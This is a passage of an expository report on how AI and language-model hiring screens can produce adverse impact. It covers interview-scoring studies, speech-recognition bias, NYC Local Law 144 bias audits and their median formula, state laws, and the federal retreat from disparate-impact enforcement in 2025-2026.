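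Human reviewers could create adverse impact after the model has finished if they accept its recommendations at different rates for different groups. Suppose a model recommends 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90. If reviewers accept 90% of the recommended men but only 70% of the recommended women, 450 men and 315 women advance, and the ratio falls to 0.70. An employer that saved only the final decisions would not know whether the model or the reviewers had caused the disparity.

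## Studies of interview scoring

Interview scores depend on how candidates speak as well as on what they have done, so a group can be disadvantaged even if its résumés are as strong as other groups'. There appear to be no published impact ratios for language models that score interviews for employers. The available studies use mock interviews, rewritten answers and invented candidates.

### From speech to a rating

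AI interviewers increasingly chain several programs together. One program turns the candidate's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program speaks it aloud. If the first program transcribes an answer incorrectly, the model may misjudge the candidate and reply with the wrong follow-up question. Ansari, Yazdani and colleagues (2025) compared different chains using data from over 300,000 AI-conducted job interviews.

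Older scoring software needed training on many answers that people had already rated. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) notes that this training tends to produce more accurate scores, but that rated answers are hard to collect when interviewers write new questions every year. A language model can score answers with just a rubric, so an employer can use it without any human ratings to check its scores against.

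The format of an answer can also affect its score. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov, 2025) describes a screening system that accepts written answers but warns candidates that these will score slightly lower than video answers. About four in five candidates never send a video. If one group is less willing or able to record one, this deduction could lower its selection rate regardless of what its members write.

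### Speech recognition errors

Major speech recognition systems make far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). These errors could cause adverse impact in interview scoring. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten actions a candidate mentions, and seven points are enough to pass. Each mention has a 5% chance of being garbled beyond recognition for one group and a 15% chance for another. Among candidates who mention eight of the actions, 94% of the first group and 66% of the second would pass, for an impact ratio of 0.70. The errors would have less effect on candidates further above the cutoff, with 99.9% and 95% passing among those who mention all ten actions.

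The best evidence on whether speech recognition errors bias interview scores in practice is fairly reassuring. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 participants, by hand and with four kinds of speech recognition. The commercial services were significantly biased in nearly all comparisons by race, sex and whether English was the speaker's second language. But when the researchers trained scoring models on each kind of transcript, the transcription errors did not meaningfully widen the gaps between groups' scores or make the scores less accurate for some groups than for others.

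However, these were not language models applying a rubric. A model trained on imperfect transcripts can learn to rely on features that the errors don't affect, but a language model might treat a garbled sentence as a sign of poor communication. An employer could check for this by having people correct a sample of transcripts, scoring both versions, and comparing the change in scores for each group. A name-swap test would not detect the problem, because the transcripts it compares would all contain the same errors.

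Some newer models process the recording itself instead of a transcript. *VIBE* (2026) found that these models' responses vary with the speaker's accent, but less when reviewing candidates than in other tasks. With recordings of 24 speakers, its measure of accent bias averaged 1.97 for reviewing candidates and 8.25 for giving advice.

### Indian and UK interviews in *Invisible Filters*

Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, compared groups and also ran a name-swap test, and the two methods gave different results. They recruited 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Each person recorded answers to five general questions, such as "Tell me about yourself", with no particular job in mind. OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the answers, and the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. After technical problems,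 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts remained.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then played the role of a recruiter and rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on statements about four traits. The researchers compared the groups with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses every possible pair of one Indian and one UK transcript, or 99 × 95 = 9,405 pairs. Counting each tie as half a pair for each group, the Indian transcript scored higher on GPT-4o's hireability rating in 2,284.5 pairs, and the UK transcript scored higher in the other 76%. This table gives the UK percentage for each trait, calculated from the published test statistics. If the groups did not differ, each percentage would be about 50%.

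| Trait | UK transcript ahead, GPT-4o | UK transcript ahead, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 76% | 80% |
| Positive impression | 77% | 80% |
| Self-promotion | 61% | 53% (not significant) |
| Storytelling | 79% | 75% |

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, 76% corresponds to a gap of about one standard deviation (SD). That gap is much larger than the gaps in most of the matched-résumé experiments.

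For the name-swap test, Rao and colleagues took 50 of the Indian transcripts and gave each one eight identities, using names that varied by gender, region (North or South India) and caste (upper or lower). GPT-4o scored all 400 versions. Region and caste had no significant effect on any trait. Gender had small effects on hireability and positive impression (p-values of about 0.03), but these were not significant in follow-up comparisons.

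An employer that ran only the name-swap test would have concluded that the model treated everyone alike. The test could not have explained the gap between countries, because the transcripts used to compare countries had no names. It also compared Indian names only with other Indian names, so it does not show how GPT-4o would respond to British names.

### Bias or communication skill?

Rao and colleagues suspected that the models preferred Western ways of speaking. They used a regression to control for vocabulary, sentence length, readability, and how often candidates used hedging words such as "maybe" or assertive words such as "clearly". UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 points higher on storytelling. Longer sentences and more readable text both lowered scores.

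The remaining gap shows only that these features do not fully explain the difference. The regression did not include age or work experience, and the groups differed greatly in age and background. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' university, while half of the UK group was 30 or older. Someone who has worked for ten years will probably find it easier to tell a story about leadership. The UK participants also spoke English as their first language. Transcription errors are a less likely explanation, because the researchers reviewed 30% of the transcripts and found mostly mistakes in names and similar details, which they removed.

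No human recruiters rated the transcripts, so it is unclear whether their scores would have shown the same gap. Human ratings would not fully settle whether the gap reflects bias, since recruiters may favor the same candidates. A better study would match candidates on age and experience and check whether the scores predict job performance equally well in both groups.

Adverse impact does not depend on the cause of a lower selection rate, so an employer would need to establish the cause only when it had to justify the screen. That justification could vary by job, since clear storytelling might be essential for a sales job and almost irrelevant for an accounts clerk.

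### Hedging and dialect

Experiments can avoid comparing unequal candidates by scoring the same answer written in different styles. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested hedging because women hedge more than men in job interviews. They used GPT-4o to add phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps" to answers to 100 interview questions without changing the content. Seven language models, most of them fairly small, gave the hedged answers an average of 2.61 out of 5 and the confident answers 3.28.

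The explanations also changed. Llama 70B described the candidate as having at least basic technical understanding in 7 of 11 confident interviews but only 2 of 11 hedged ones, although the technical content was identical.

The likely effect on women is much smaller than this suggests, because a large penalty for a style causes a large gap between groups only if they differ greatly in how often they use it. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. If hedging at the women's rate lowers a score by 0.67 points and the penalty grows in proportion, women would score about 0.05 points lower than men because of hedging. In the real transcripts that Rao and colleagues collected, the amount of hedging did not significantly predict scores.

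Dialect may produce larger differences between groups. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models were biased against tweets in African American English relative to standard American English, both when they judged each tweet separately and, more strongly, when they compared two directly. Candidates probably speak more formally in an interview than they write on social media, so the effect on interview scores could be smaller. Still, the gap might be larger when an employer has a model rank transcripts against each other than when it has the model score them individually.

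### How repeatable are interview ratings?

In *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate answers to ten behavioral questions, such as how the candidate had handled a conflict. The answers came from a popular interview preparation guide. The models rated each answer on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire" and produced 4,600 ratings in total. The temperature was set to zero or the lowest available. This table gives the results for five of the models.

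| Model | ICC | Answers that got the same rating on every repeat | SD of average ratings across the ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-pro | 0.85 | 80% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 80% to 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 | 20% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.34 | 60% to 80% | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.16 | 10% to 50% | 0.26 |

The ranges run from the worst to the best of several sets of repeats. GPT-5.4-mini usually gave an answer the same rating each time, but its ICC is low because, like Grok 3 in the résumé tests, it hardly varied its ratings from one answer to another. Gemini 3 Flash changed its ratings far more often but has a higher ICC because it distinguished more between answers.

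Zhang, Ghassemi and colleagues had earlier found insufficient repeatability when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated video interviews from 685 people.

Changing the model could affect scores more than rerunning the same model. GPT-5.4-pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated both "Leaning Hire" every time. If "Leaning Hire" were the cutoff, both answers would always fail with GPT-5.4-pro and always pass with GPT-5.4-mini. The rankings by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro had a correlation of only 0.31, but with just ten answers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to nearly 0.8.

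Zhu and colleagues also report that the type of question changed ratings by up to two grades. But each question had its own answer, so some answers may have been worse. Alsayed notes in *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) that Stockdale, Hickman and Liu have examined how the model, prompt and evaluation design influence interview scores. Evidence that one model's ratings are valid may not apply after an employer changes any of these.

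### How a rating becomes a selection rate

A five-point rating gives an employer few possible cutoffs. Of the ratings that Zhu and colleagues collected, 77% were "Leaning Hire", 14% were "Leaning No Hire", 8% were "Hire" and almost none were at either extreme. The ratings may be clustered partly because the answers all came from a guide to answering well. With ratings like these, an employer could pass about 86% of candidates by accepting "Leaning Hire" or better, or about 9% by requiring at least "Hire". It could not pass half of them without another way to choose among those rated "Leaning Hire".

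As with résumé scores, the same gap produces a lower impact ratio at a stricter cutoff. The following table assumes that the underlying scores follow bell curves and that the higher-scoring group passes at one of two rates. The larger gap, 1 SD, is implied by GPT-4o's hireability scores in *Invisible Filters*. The smaller gap comes from *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, which tested older, specially trained scoring models and found that no group scored more than 0.14 SD below its comparison group.

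| Gap between groups | Higher group's selection rate | Lower group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 SD | 86% | 83% | 0.96 |
| 0.14 SD | 9% | 6.9% | 0.77 |
| 1 SD | 86% | 53% | 0.62 |
| 1 SD | 9% | 1.0% | 0.11 |

The lenient cutoff, which 86% of the higher-scoring group passes, is 1.08 SD below that group's average. With the larger gap of one SD, the cutoff is only 0.08 SD below the other group's average, so 53% of that group passes. A gap of one SD fails the four-fifths rule at both cutoffs, and a gap of 0.14 SD, which psychologists would usually call trivial, fails at the strict one.

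Combining ratings of several competencies, such as leadership and problem-solving, can also widen the gap. Suppose an employer averages k ratings with equal spread, each with the same gap d, and any two ratings have a correlation of r within each group. Then

gap in the average = d × √[k / (1 + (k − 1)r)]

If two groups differ by 0.3 SD on each of four ratings, and the ratings correlate at 0.5 with each other, the groups differ by 0.38 SD on the average. The gap is larger because averaging cancels some of the differences between individuals but leaves the difference between groups. If half of the higher-scoring group passes, the impact ratio falls from 0.76 with one rating to 0.70 with the average. The average might still be the better measure of ability, so the lower ratio alone is not a reason to drop it.

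When gaps differ between competencies, the weight an employer gives each one affects the impact ratio. Calculated the same way as for hireability, GPT-4o's gap between UK and Indian transcripts was about 1.1 SD for storytelling and 0.4 SD for self-promotion, so giving storytelling more weight would lower the ratio.

### Withholding unstable decisions

An employer could let the model decline to decide when an answer contains too little evidence or when the result depends on the answer's wording. Alsayed tested this with 540 answers that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations, nine for each of 60 scenarios. Of each nine, three were meant to show competence, three to show poor practice, and three to contain too little information to tell. Within each set of three, one answer used standard phrasing, one was conversational and one was concise.

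The possible decisions were to advance the candidate, not advance them, or defer. The simplest method averaged scores on three criteria and deferred when the average was in the middle. Another classified the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. Alsayed then added a check that any quotation supporting the classification appeared in the answer, and finally a stability check. If a separate AI-assisted review judged the three phrasings equivalent but they got different decisions, all three were deferred. This table covers the 216 answers in the final test.

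| Method | Advanced or rejected | Disagreed with the reference decision | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 154 (71%) | 3 (1.9%) | 62 |
| Evidence classification | 200 (93%) | 9 (4.5%) | 16 |
| With quotation check | 195 (90%) | 8 (4.1%) | 21 |
| With quotation and stability checks | 184 (85%) | 7 (3.8%) | 32 |

The stability check deferred 11 more answers, but the model's original decisions on ten of these had agreed with the reference. The ten came from five sets of three phrasings. In each set, the reference decision was to advance all three, but the model advanced two and deferred the third, so the check deferred them all. The check looked more useful in an earlier round, where 11 of the 26 decisions it withheld had disagreed with the reference.

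These figures do not show that any method makes better hiring decisions. The reference decisions came mostly from AI, and the same family of models wrote the answers. The 216 answers came from only 24 scenarios, so they are not independent. Alsayed wrote the test scenarios after seeing the earlier results, although the decision rules stayed fixed.

A real candidate gives an answer only once, so an employer would have to create the other phrasings itself. Writing equivalent phrasings is difficult. In the final test, 25 of the 72 sets failed the review for equivalence. Alsayed did not test demographic groups, so it is unknown whether deferrals would be more common for some groups.

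### How to count deferrals

Whether a screen passes the four-fifths rule can depend on how deferred candidates are treated. Suppose 200 men and 200 women complete an interview. The model advances 120 men, rejects 60 and defers 20. It advances 90 women, rejects 50 and defers 60. Recruiters later review the deferred candidates and advance half of each group.

| Treatment of deferred candidates | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
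|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 120 of 180 (67%) | 90 of 140 (64%) | 0.96 |
| Count them as not passing | 120 of 200 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Count them as passing | 140 of 200 (70%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 0.93 (men lower) |
| Use the result after review | 130 of 200 (65%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.92 |

Leaving deferred candidates out of the calculation is the hardest choice to defend, because a model could improve its ratio by deferring women it would otherwise have rejected. The result after review best describes who got through the whole step. Until then, the employer should count deferred candidates as not having passed. If nobody ever reviews them, they have in effect been rejected, and the ratio stays at 0.75. Alsayed also warns that deferring a decision is not the same as effective human oversight.

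The employer should also report the deferral rates, which are 10% for men and 30% for women here. A deferred candidate can miss out on a job if the vacancies fill during the delay.

The impact ratio also depends on whether candidates who withdraw while waiting are counted. In their 1979 answers, the EEOC and the other agencies said that someone who voluntarily withdraws no longer counts as an applicant. Suppose 30 of the 60 deferred women withdraw when asked for a second interview, and recruiters advance 15 of the other 30. Women's selection rate is 105 of 170 (62%) if those who withdrew are excluded, for an impact ratio of 0.95, and 105 of 200 (52.5%) if they are included, for a ratio of 0.81. An employer should calculate both ratios, because the extra interview may have disproportionately discouraged women.

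### When AI asks the questions and people decide

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested AI as an interviewer rather than a scorer. The experiment randomly assigned job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews and made the hiring decisions. The experiment covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer.

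This result provides little evidence about whether a language model would rate the interviews fairly, because no model made the decisions. An overall increase in offers can also hide a new disparity. If equal numbers of men and women applied, and the offer rate rose from 10% to 12% for men and from 10% to 10.4% for women, total offers would rise by 12%, but the impact ratio would fall from 1 to 0.87.

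The design would nevertheless suit a study of adverse impact. Random assignment makes the two sets of applicants comparable, so any difference between their impact ratios larger than chance would produce would come from the interviewer. The study would need to include applicants whose interviews failed. Technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. If poor connections or unfamiliar accents caused more failures in one demographic group, leaving those applicants out would hide part of the disparity.

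## Bias audits required by city and state law

Employers seldom publish how many applicants from each group pass their screens. New York City's Local Law 144 makes some of them publish these figures by requiring a yearly "bias audit" of certain hiring software. Unlike most of the experiments, the published audits cover tools that employers use. But an employer can comply with the law using an audit based largely on other companies' applicants, and the city's formula for tools that output scores can give erratic results when applied to a language model's scores.

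### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed its bias audit law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rule, which took effect on July 5, 2023. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output" about a candidate, such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. The law applies only if the employer considers nothing else, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence, including a person's judgment.

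An employer that combines a language model's score with a recruiter's rating and a skills test needs an audit if the model's score has 40% of the weight and the others have 30% each. If all three have equal weight, the employer needs an audit only if it lets the model's score overrule the other two. The rule also does not cover programs that only transcribe an interview or extract text from a PDF, although their errors can change the model's score.

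The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. In a full audit, the auditor calculates 23 impact ratios, covering men and women, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The federal Guidelines do not require ratios for the combinations. The employer then posts a summary on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice and tell them how to request an alternative process, but it does not have to offer one.

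New York City's bias audit law sets no minimum impact ratio. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) took its formula from the section of the Uniform Guidelines that contains the four-fifths rule but did not adopt the 80% threshold. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

New York City does not require auditors to test for statistical significance. In DCWP's main example, a résumé screener selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is statistically significant (z = 2.6). The only ratio below 0.80 in the example is 0.789, for Native American women. The screener selected 7 of the 17 women in that group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

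An auditor could leave that ratio out, because the rule lets auditors exclude any category with less than 2% of the people in the data. The auditor would still have to justify the exclusion and publish the group's size and selection rate. A percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is too small. DCWP's second example has only 168 candidates, so the auditor must report a ratio even for a group of four. In an audit of a million people, the auditor could exclude a group of 19,000.

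### When many candidates have the median score

For tools that output scores, the audit does not use the employer's cutoff. It uses the median of everyone scored:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median / people in the group

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest group's scoring rate

In DCWP's example, exactly 84 of the 168 candidates score above the median because none tie at it, but language models often give many candidates the same score. Suppose a model scores 100 men and 100 women from 1 to 10, and the auditor runs it twice.

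| Score | Men, first run | Women, first run | Men, second run | Women, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or lower | 20 | 22 | 20 | 22 |
| 7 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 30 |
| 8 | 34 | 37 | 35 | 38 |
| 9 or 10 | 18 | 10 | 18 | 10 |

The two runs differ only in that one man and one woman rise from 7 to 8 in the second. In the first run, 101 of the 200 candidates score 7 or lower, so the median is 7. The scoring rates are 52% for men and 47% for women, a ratio of 0.90. In the second run, only 99 candidates score 7 or lower, so the median is 8, and candidates who score 8 no longer count as above it. The scoring rates drop to 18% for men and 10% for women, and the ratio falls to 0.56.

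The average score has risen by a hundredth of a point. If the employer's cutoff is 8, the impact ratio of its decisions is 0.90 in the first run and 0.91 in the second, so the second audit would report a severe disparity that those decisions do not have. If the employer interviews only people who score 9 or 10, the first audit would miss a disparity. A jump this large needs nearly half of the candidates to be at or below some score, which won't be true of every tool. An auditor can check for the problem by counting ties, and can avoid it by also reporting the ratio at the employer's own cutoff.

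Real scores do bunch together in this way. GPT-4o selected about 68% of candidates in the test by Anzenberg and colleagues, which counted everyone at the median as selected. No more than half of any sample can score above its median, so at least about 18% must have tied at it. The city's rule would not count those candidates as selected, so a Local Law 144 audit of the same scores could produce considerably different ratios.

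The interview ratings that Zhu and colleagues collected are even more concentrated. The median rating is "Leaning Hire", and only about 9% of ratings are higher, so an audit of those ratings would in effect test a very strict cutoff. In the extreme case, where a model gives its top score to more than half of the candidates, nobody can score above the median, so every group's scoring rate is zero and the ratio is undefined.

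The median can mislead even without ties. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object in *Auditing the Audits* that employers set their own thresholds, often far from the median. For two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves with means a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the impact ratio is 0.82 at the median but 0.64 if the employer advances only the top 10% of candidates.

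Before the rule was final, the auditing company Holistic AI told the city it was concerned that the metric could also be misleading when scores have two peaks. Its comment is listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. Suppose half of the men score 90, half of the women score 70, and everyone else scores 50. The median is 60, and half of each group scores above it, so the ratio is a perfect 1. But with a cutoff of 80, half of the men and none of the women would pass.

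### Whose data the audit uses

An audit should normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. Those records can come from several employers. An employer may rely on an audit of pooled data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution.

Pooling gives the auditor larger samples, but it can hide the disparities that matter to a particular employer. Bommasani and colleagues report that in the pymetrics records, the impact ratio for black applicants was 0.94 in sales jobs and 0.65 in architecture and engineering, though the second figure covers only eight positions. A firm hiring engineers would learn little from an audit dominated by sales applicants.

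If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP does not define that phrase, and its meaning is unclear because statistical significance is a property of a difference between groups, not of an audit. A tool that treats everyone equally might never produce a significant difference, however many people it scores. DCWP presumably meant that the sample should be large enough to detect a disparity, but then it would have to specify the size of the disparity and the required probability of detecting it.

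The rule also has no test for when a changed tool counts as a new one. Three years of historical data from a language-model screener could combine many model versions and prompts, including some that the vendor has withdrawn. A vendor could also replace the model a week after the audit, and the employer might keep citing that audit for the rest of the year.

The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each category, their rates and ratios, and the date the employer began using the tool. It does not have to identify the model version or the prompt, report how scores vary between reruns, or disclose that the tool uses a language model, though an auditor could add all of this voluntarily.

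### What employers have published

Early on, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found that only 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates. They chose the term "null compliance" because a missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its recruiters don't rely on the score heavily enough for the law to apply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that about 25 companies had filed audits by September 2024 and that some employers had avoided the tools altogether.

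Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits. By early November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organizations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The law requires a new audit every year, but they could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports they found for 2023.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex, rather than sex alone. This result is compatible with the earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.80, because one audit can contain many ratios. If each ratio had a 4% chance of being low, independently of the others, an audit with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio 61% of the time. The ratios in an audit are not independent,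 and many audits omit some groups, but the calculation shows why a single low ratio is weak evidence against a tool.

The published audits may also overrepresent favorable results, because an employer that posts a low ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence. Consumer Reports' *New Research* discusses why employers might withhold bad results.

Gerchick and colleagues found that many ratios were based on poor data. About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and for another 9% the type of data was unclear. One auditor had generated fictional applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores contained no information about how the tool treats anyone. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate.

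Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included figures from the same analyses of tools made by HireVue, a video interviewing company. The city allows this, but it means that the 116 audits are not all independent tests. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most successful one.

Most audits did not identify the job, and 86% omitted the date the employer began using the tool, which the rule requires. Version numbers were also often missing. When a ratio changed between 2023 and 2024, Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the vendor had altered the tool or different people had applied. For a language-model screener, a changed prompt could also explain the difference.

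### How far missing data could move the ratios

Some candidates' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits, and in several the unknown candidates far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s passed, and the audit left out x people, then

s / (n + x) ≤ group's selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

In DCWP's résumé example, the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. The lower limit for the black selection rate is 170/640 (27%), which would be the rate if all 250 were black and failed. The upper limit is 420/640 (66%), which would be the rate if all 250 were black and passed. If the white selection rate stays at 52%, the ratio of the black rate to the white rate could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, compared with the reported 0.84.

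When this method was applied to the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.80. That is a worst case, since the missing candidates will rarely all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that missing candidates had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Under that assumption, about 38 of the missing candidates in DCWP's example would be black, and if all of them had failed, the ratio would be 0.77.

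An auditor can narrow the range without knowing the missing people's race by reporting how many of them passed. If 120 of the 250 passed, the missing people could include at most 130 black applicants who failed and at most 120 who passed. The ratio would then be between 0.63 and 1.10. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report results for people of unknown race or sex, which the city does not currently require.

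### Enforcement by the city

Employers that break the law face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but for the first two years they had little reason to expect them. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the head of DCWP, told the city council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to address this. Mayuga added that there had been few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

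The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reviewed DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DCWP received only two complaints about these tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026). The number may be low partly because complaints didn't reach the agency. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's hotline, never reached DCWP. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

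Better call routing would probably not be enough, because a rejected candidate sees only one decision and cannot know whether the employer's tool has an adverse impact or whether it needed an audit.

The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies' published audits, in which DCWP had found one problem, and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and where employers had posted the results. They are potential breaches of the audit law, not findings that a tool discriminated.

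DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller identified. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which performs these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

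The city's approach has become more assertive in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under DCWP's current commissioner, Sam Levine. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In May, a council member proposed a new office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. More inspections could make employers post the required audits but would not change the median formula or the rules on pooled data.

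### State requirements

Most of the state laws prohibit discriminatory effects or make an employer's testing relevant if someone sues, but unlike the city's law, they don't require the employer to publish impact ratios.

California's regulations on automated decision systems in employment took effect in October 2025. They do not require a bias audit, but a court or agency can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. Those using a language model therefore have reason to save its prompts and model versions and to retest after updates. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, July 2026) describes employers' obligations there as increasingly complex.

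An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect. It also requires them to tell candidates when they use AI and forbids using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. The amendment does not include the four-fifths rule or any other statistical test for how large a difference between groups counts as discriminatory.

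In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a general rule on disparate impact that covers automated hiring tools. New York State has also amended its Human Rights Law so that an actual or predictable adverse effect is enough to establish an initial case of discrimination, whatever the employer intended, according to Mondaq's *New York State and City Legislative Update*.

Colorado's 2024 AI law came closest to requiring regular audits. As first passed, it would have required many employers to assess their AI hiring tools for the risk of discrimination at least once a year and after any substantial modification. Reassessment after modifications would have suited language models, whose versions change more often than once a year. But the law did not specify an impact ratio or a significance test, and the legislature postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

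## Federal law in 2026 and the lawsuits over AI screening

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law against employers, and the EEOC plans to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines. But Congress has not changed Title VII, so rejected applicants can still sue. The leading case on AI screening, *Mobley v. Workday*, has continued despite the change in federal policy.

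### The federal retreat since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability. In a passage the Justice Department has quoted, he objects that such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination when outcomes differ between groups.

The EEOC soon moved to drop a lawsuit against Sheetz, a chain of convenience stores whose criminal record checks had rejected 14.5% of black applicants and less than 8% of white ones. The ratio of the pass rates was about 0.93, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, so the agency would not have brought the case if it had relied on that rule alone. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. A worker must file a charge, which is a formal complaint, with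 the agency before suing under Title VII. The worker can still sue after the EEOC closes the charge, but without the agency's investigators to find out how a screening tool treated other applicants.

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate impact provisions of Title VII were constitutional as the agency had interpreted them. On June 9 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were not.

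In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). As of early December 2026, there appears to be no final rule.

### The argument against the Guidelines

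The Office of Legal Counsel argued that disparate impact liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its practices until its hiring numbers look balanced. The Constitution forbids the government from discriminating by race, and the office reasoned that the government cannot get around that ban by pressuring private employers to discriminate.

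In the office's view, the Guidelines add to the pressure by making it hard to justify a practice. An employer whose selection process has an adverse impact must normally produce a validation study, which is evidence that the process measures or predicts job performance. The office counted 34 "essential" documentation items for a study that compares scores with job performance, and 19 for one that shows a test covers the content of the job. The Guidelines don't require a study when there is no adverse impact, but the office said an employer has to analyze its results by group to find out whether there is any.

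The opinion objects specifically to the validation requirements and to separate EEOC rules that encourage affirmative action. It does not discuss the 80% threshold.

The office proposed three limits that it considered necessary to keep Title VII constitutional:

- **Business necessity should be easy to show.** An employer would need only a rational connection between the practice and a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would count as job-related unless the plaintiff could show otherwise.
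- **Plaintiffs must prove causation.** They would have to identify a specific practice and show that it caused the disparity, starting with factual allegations in the complaint.
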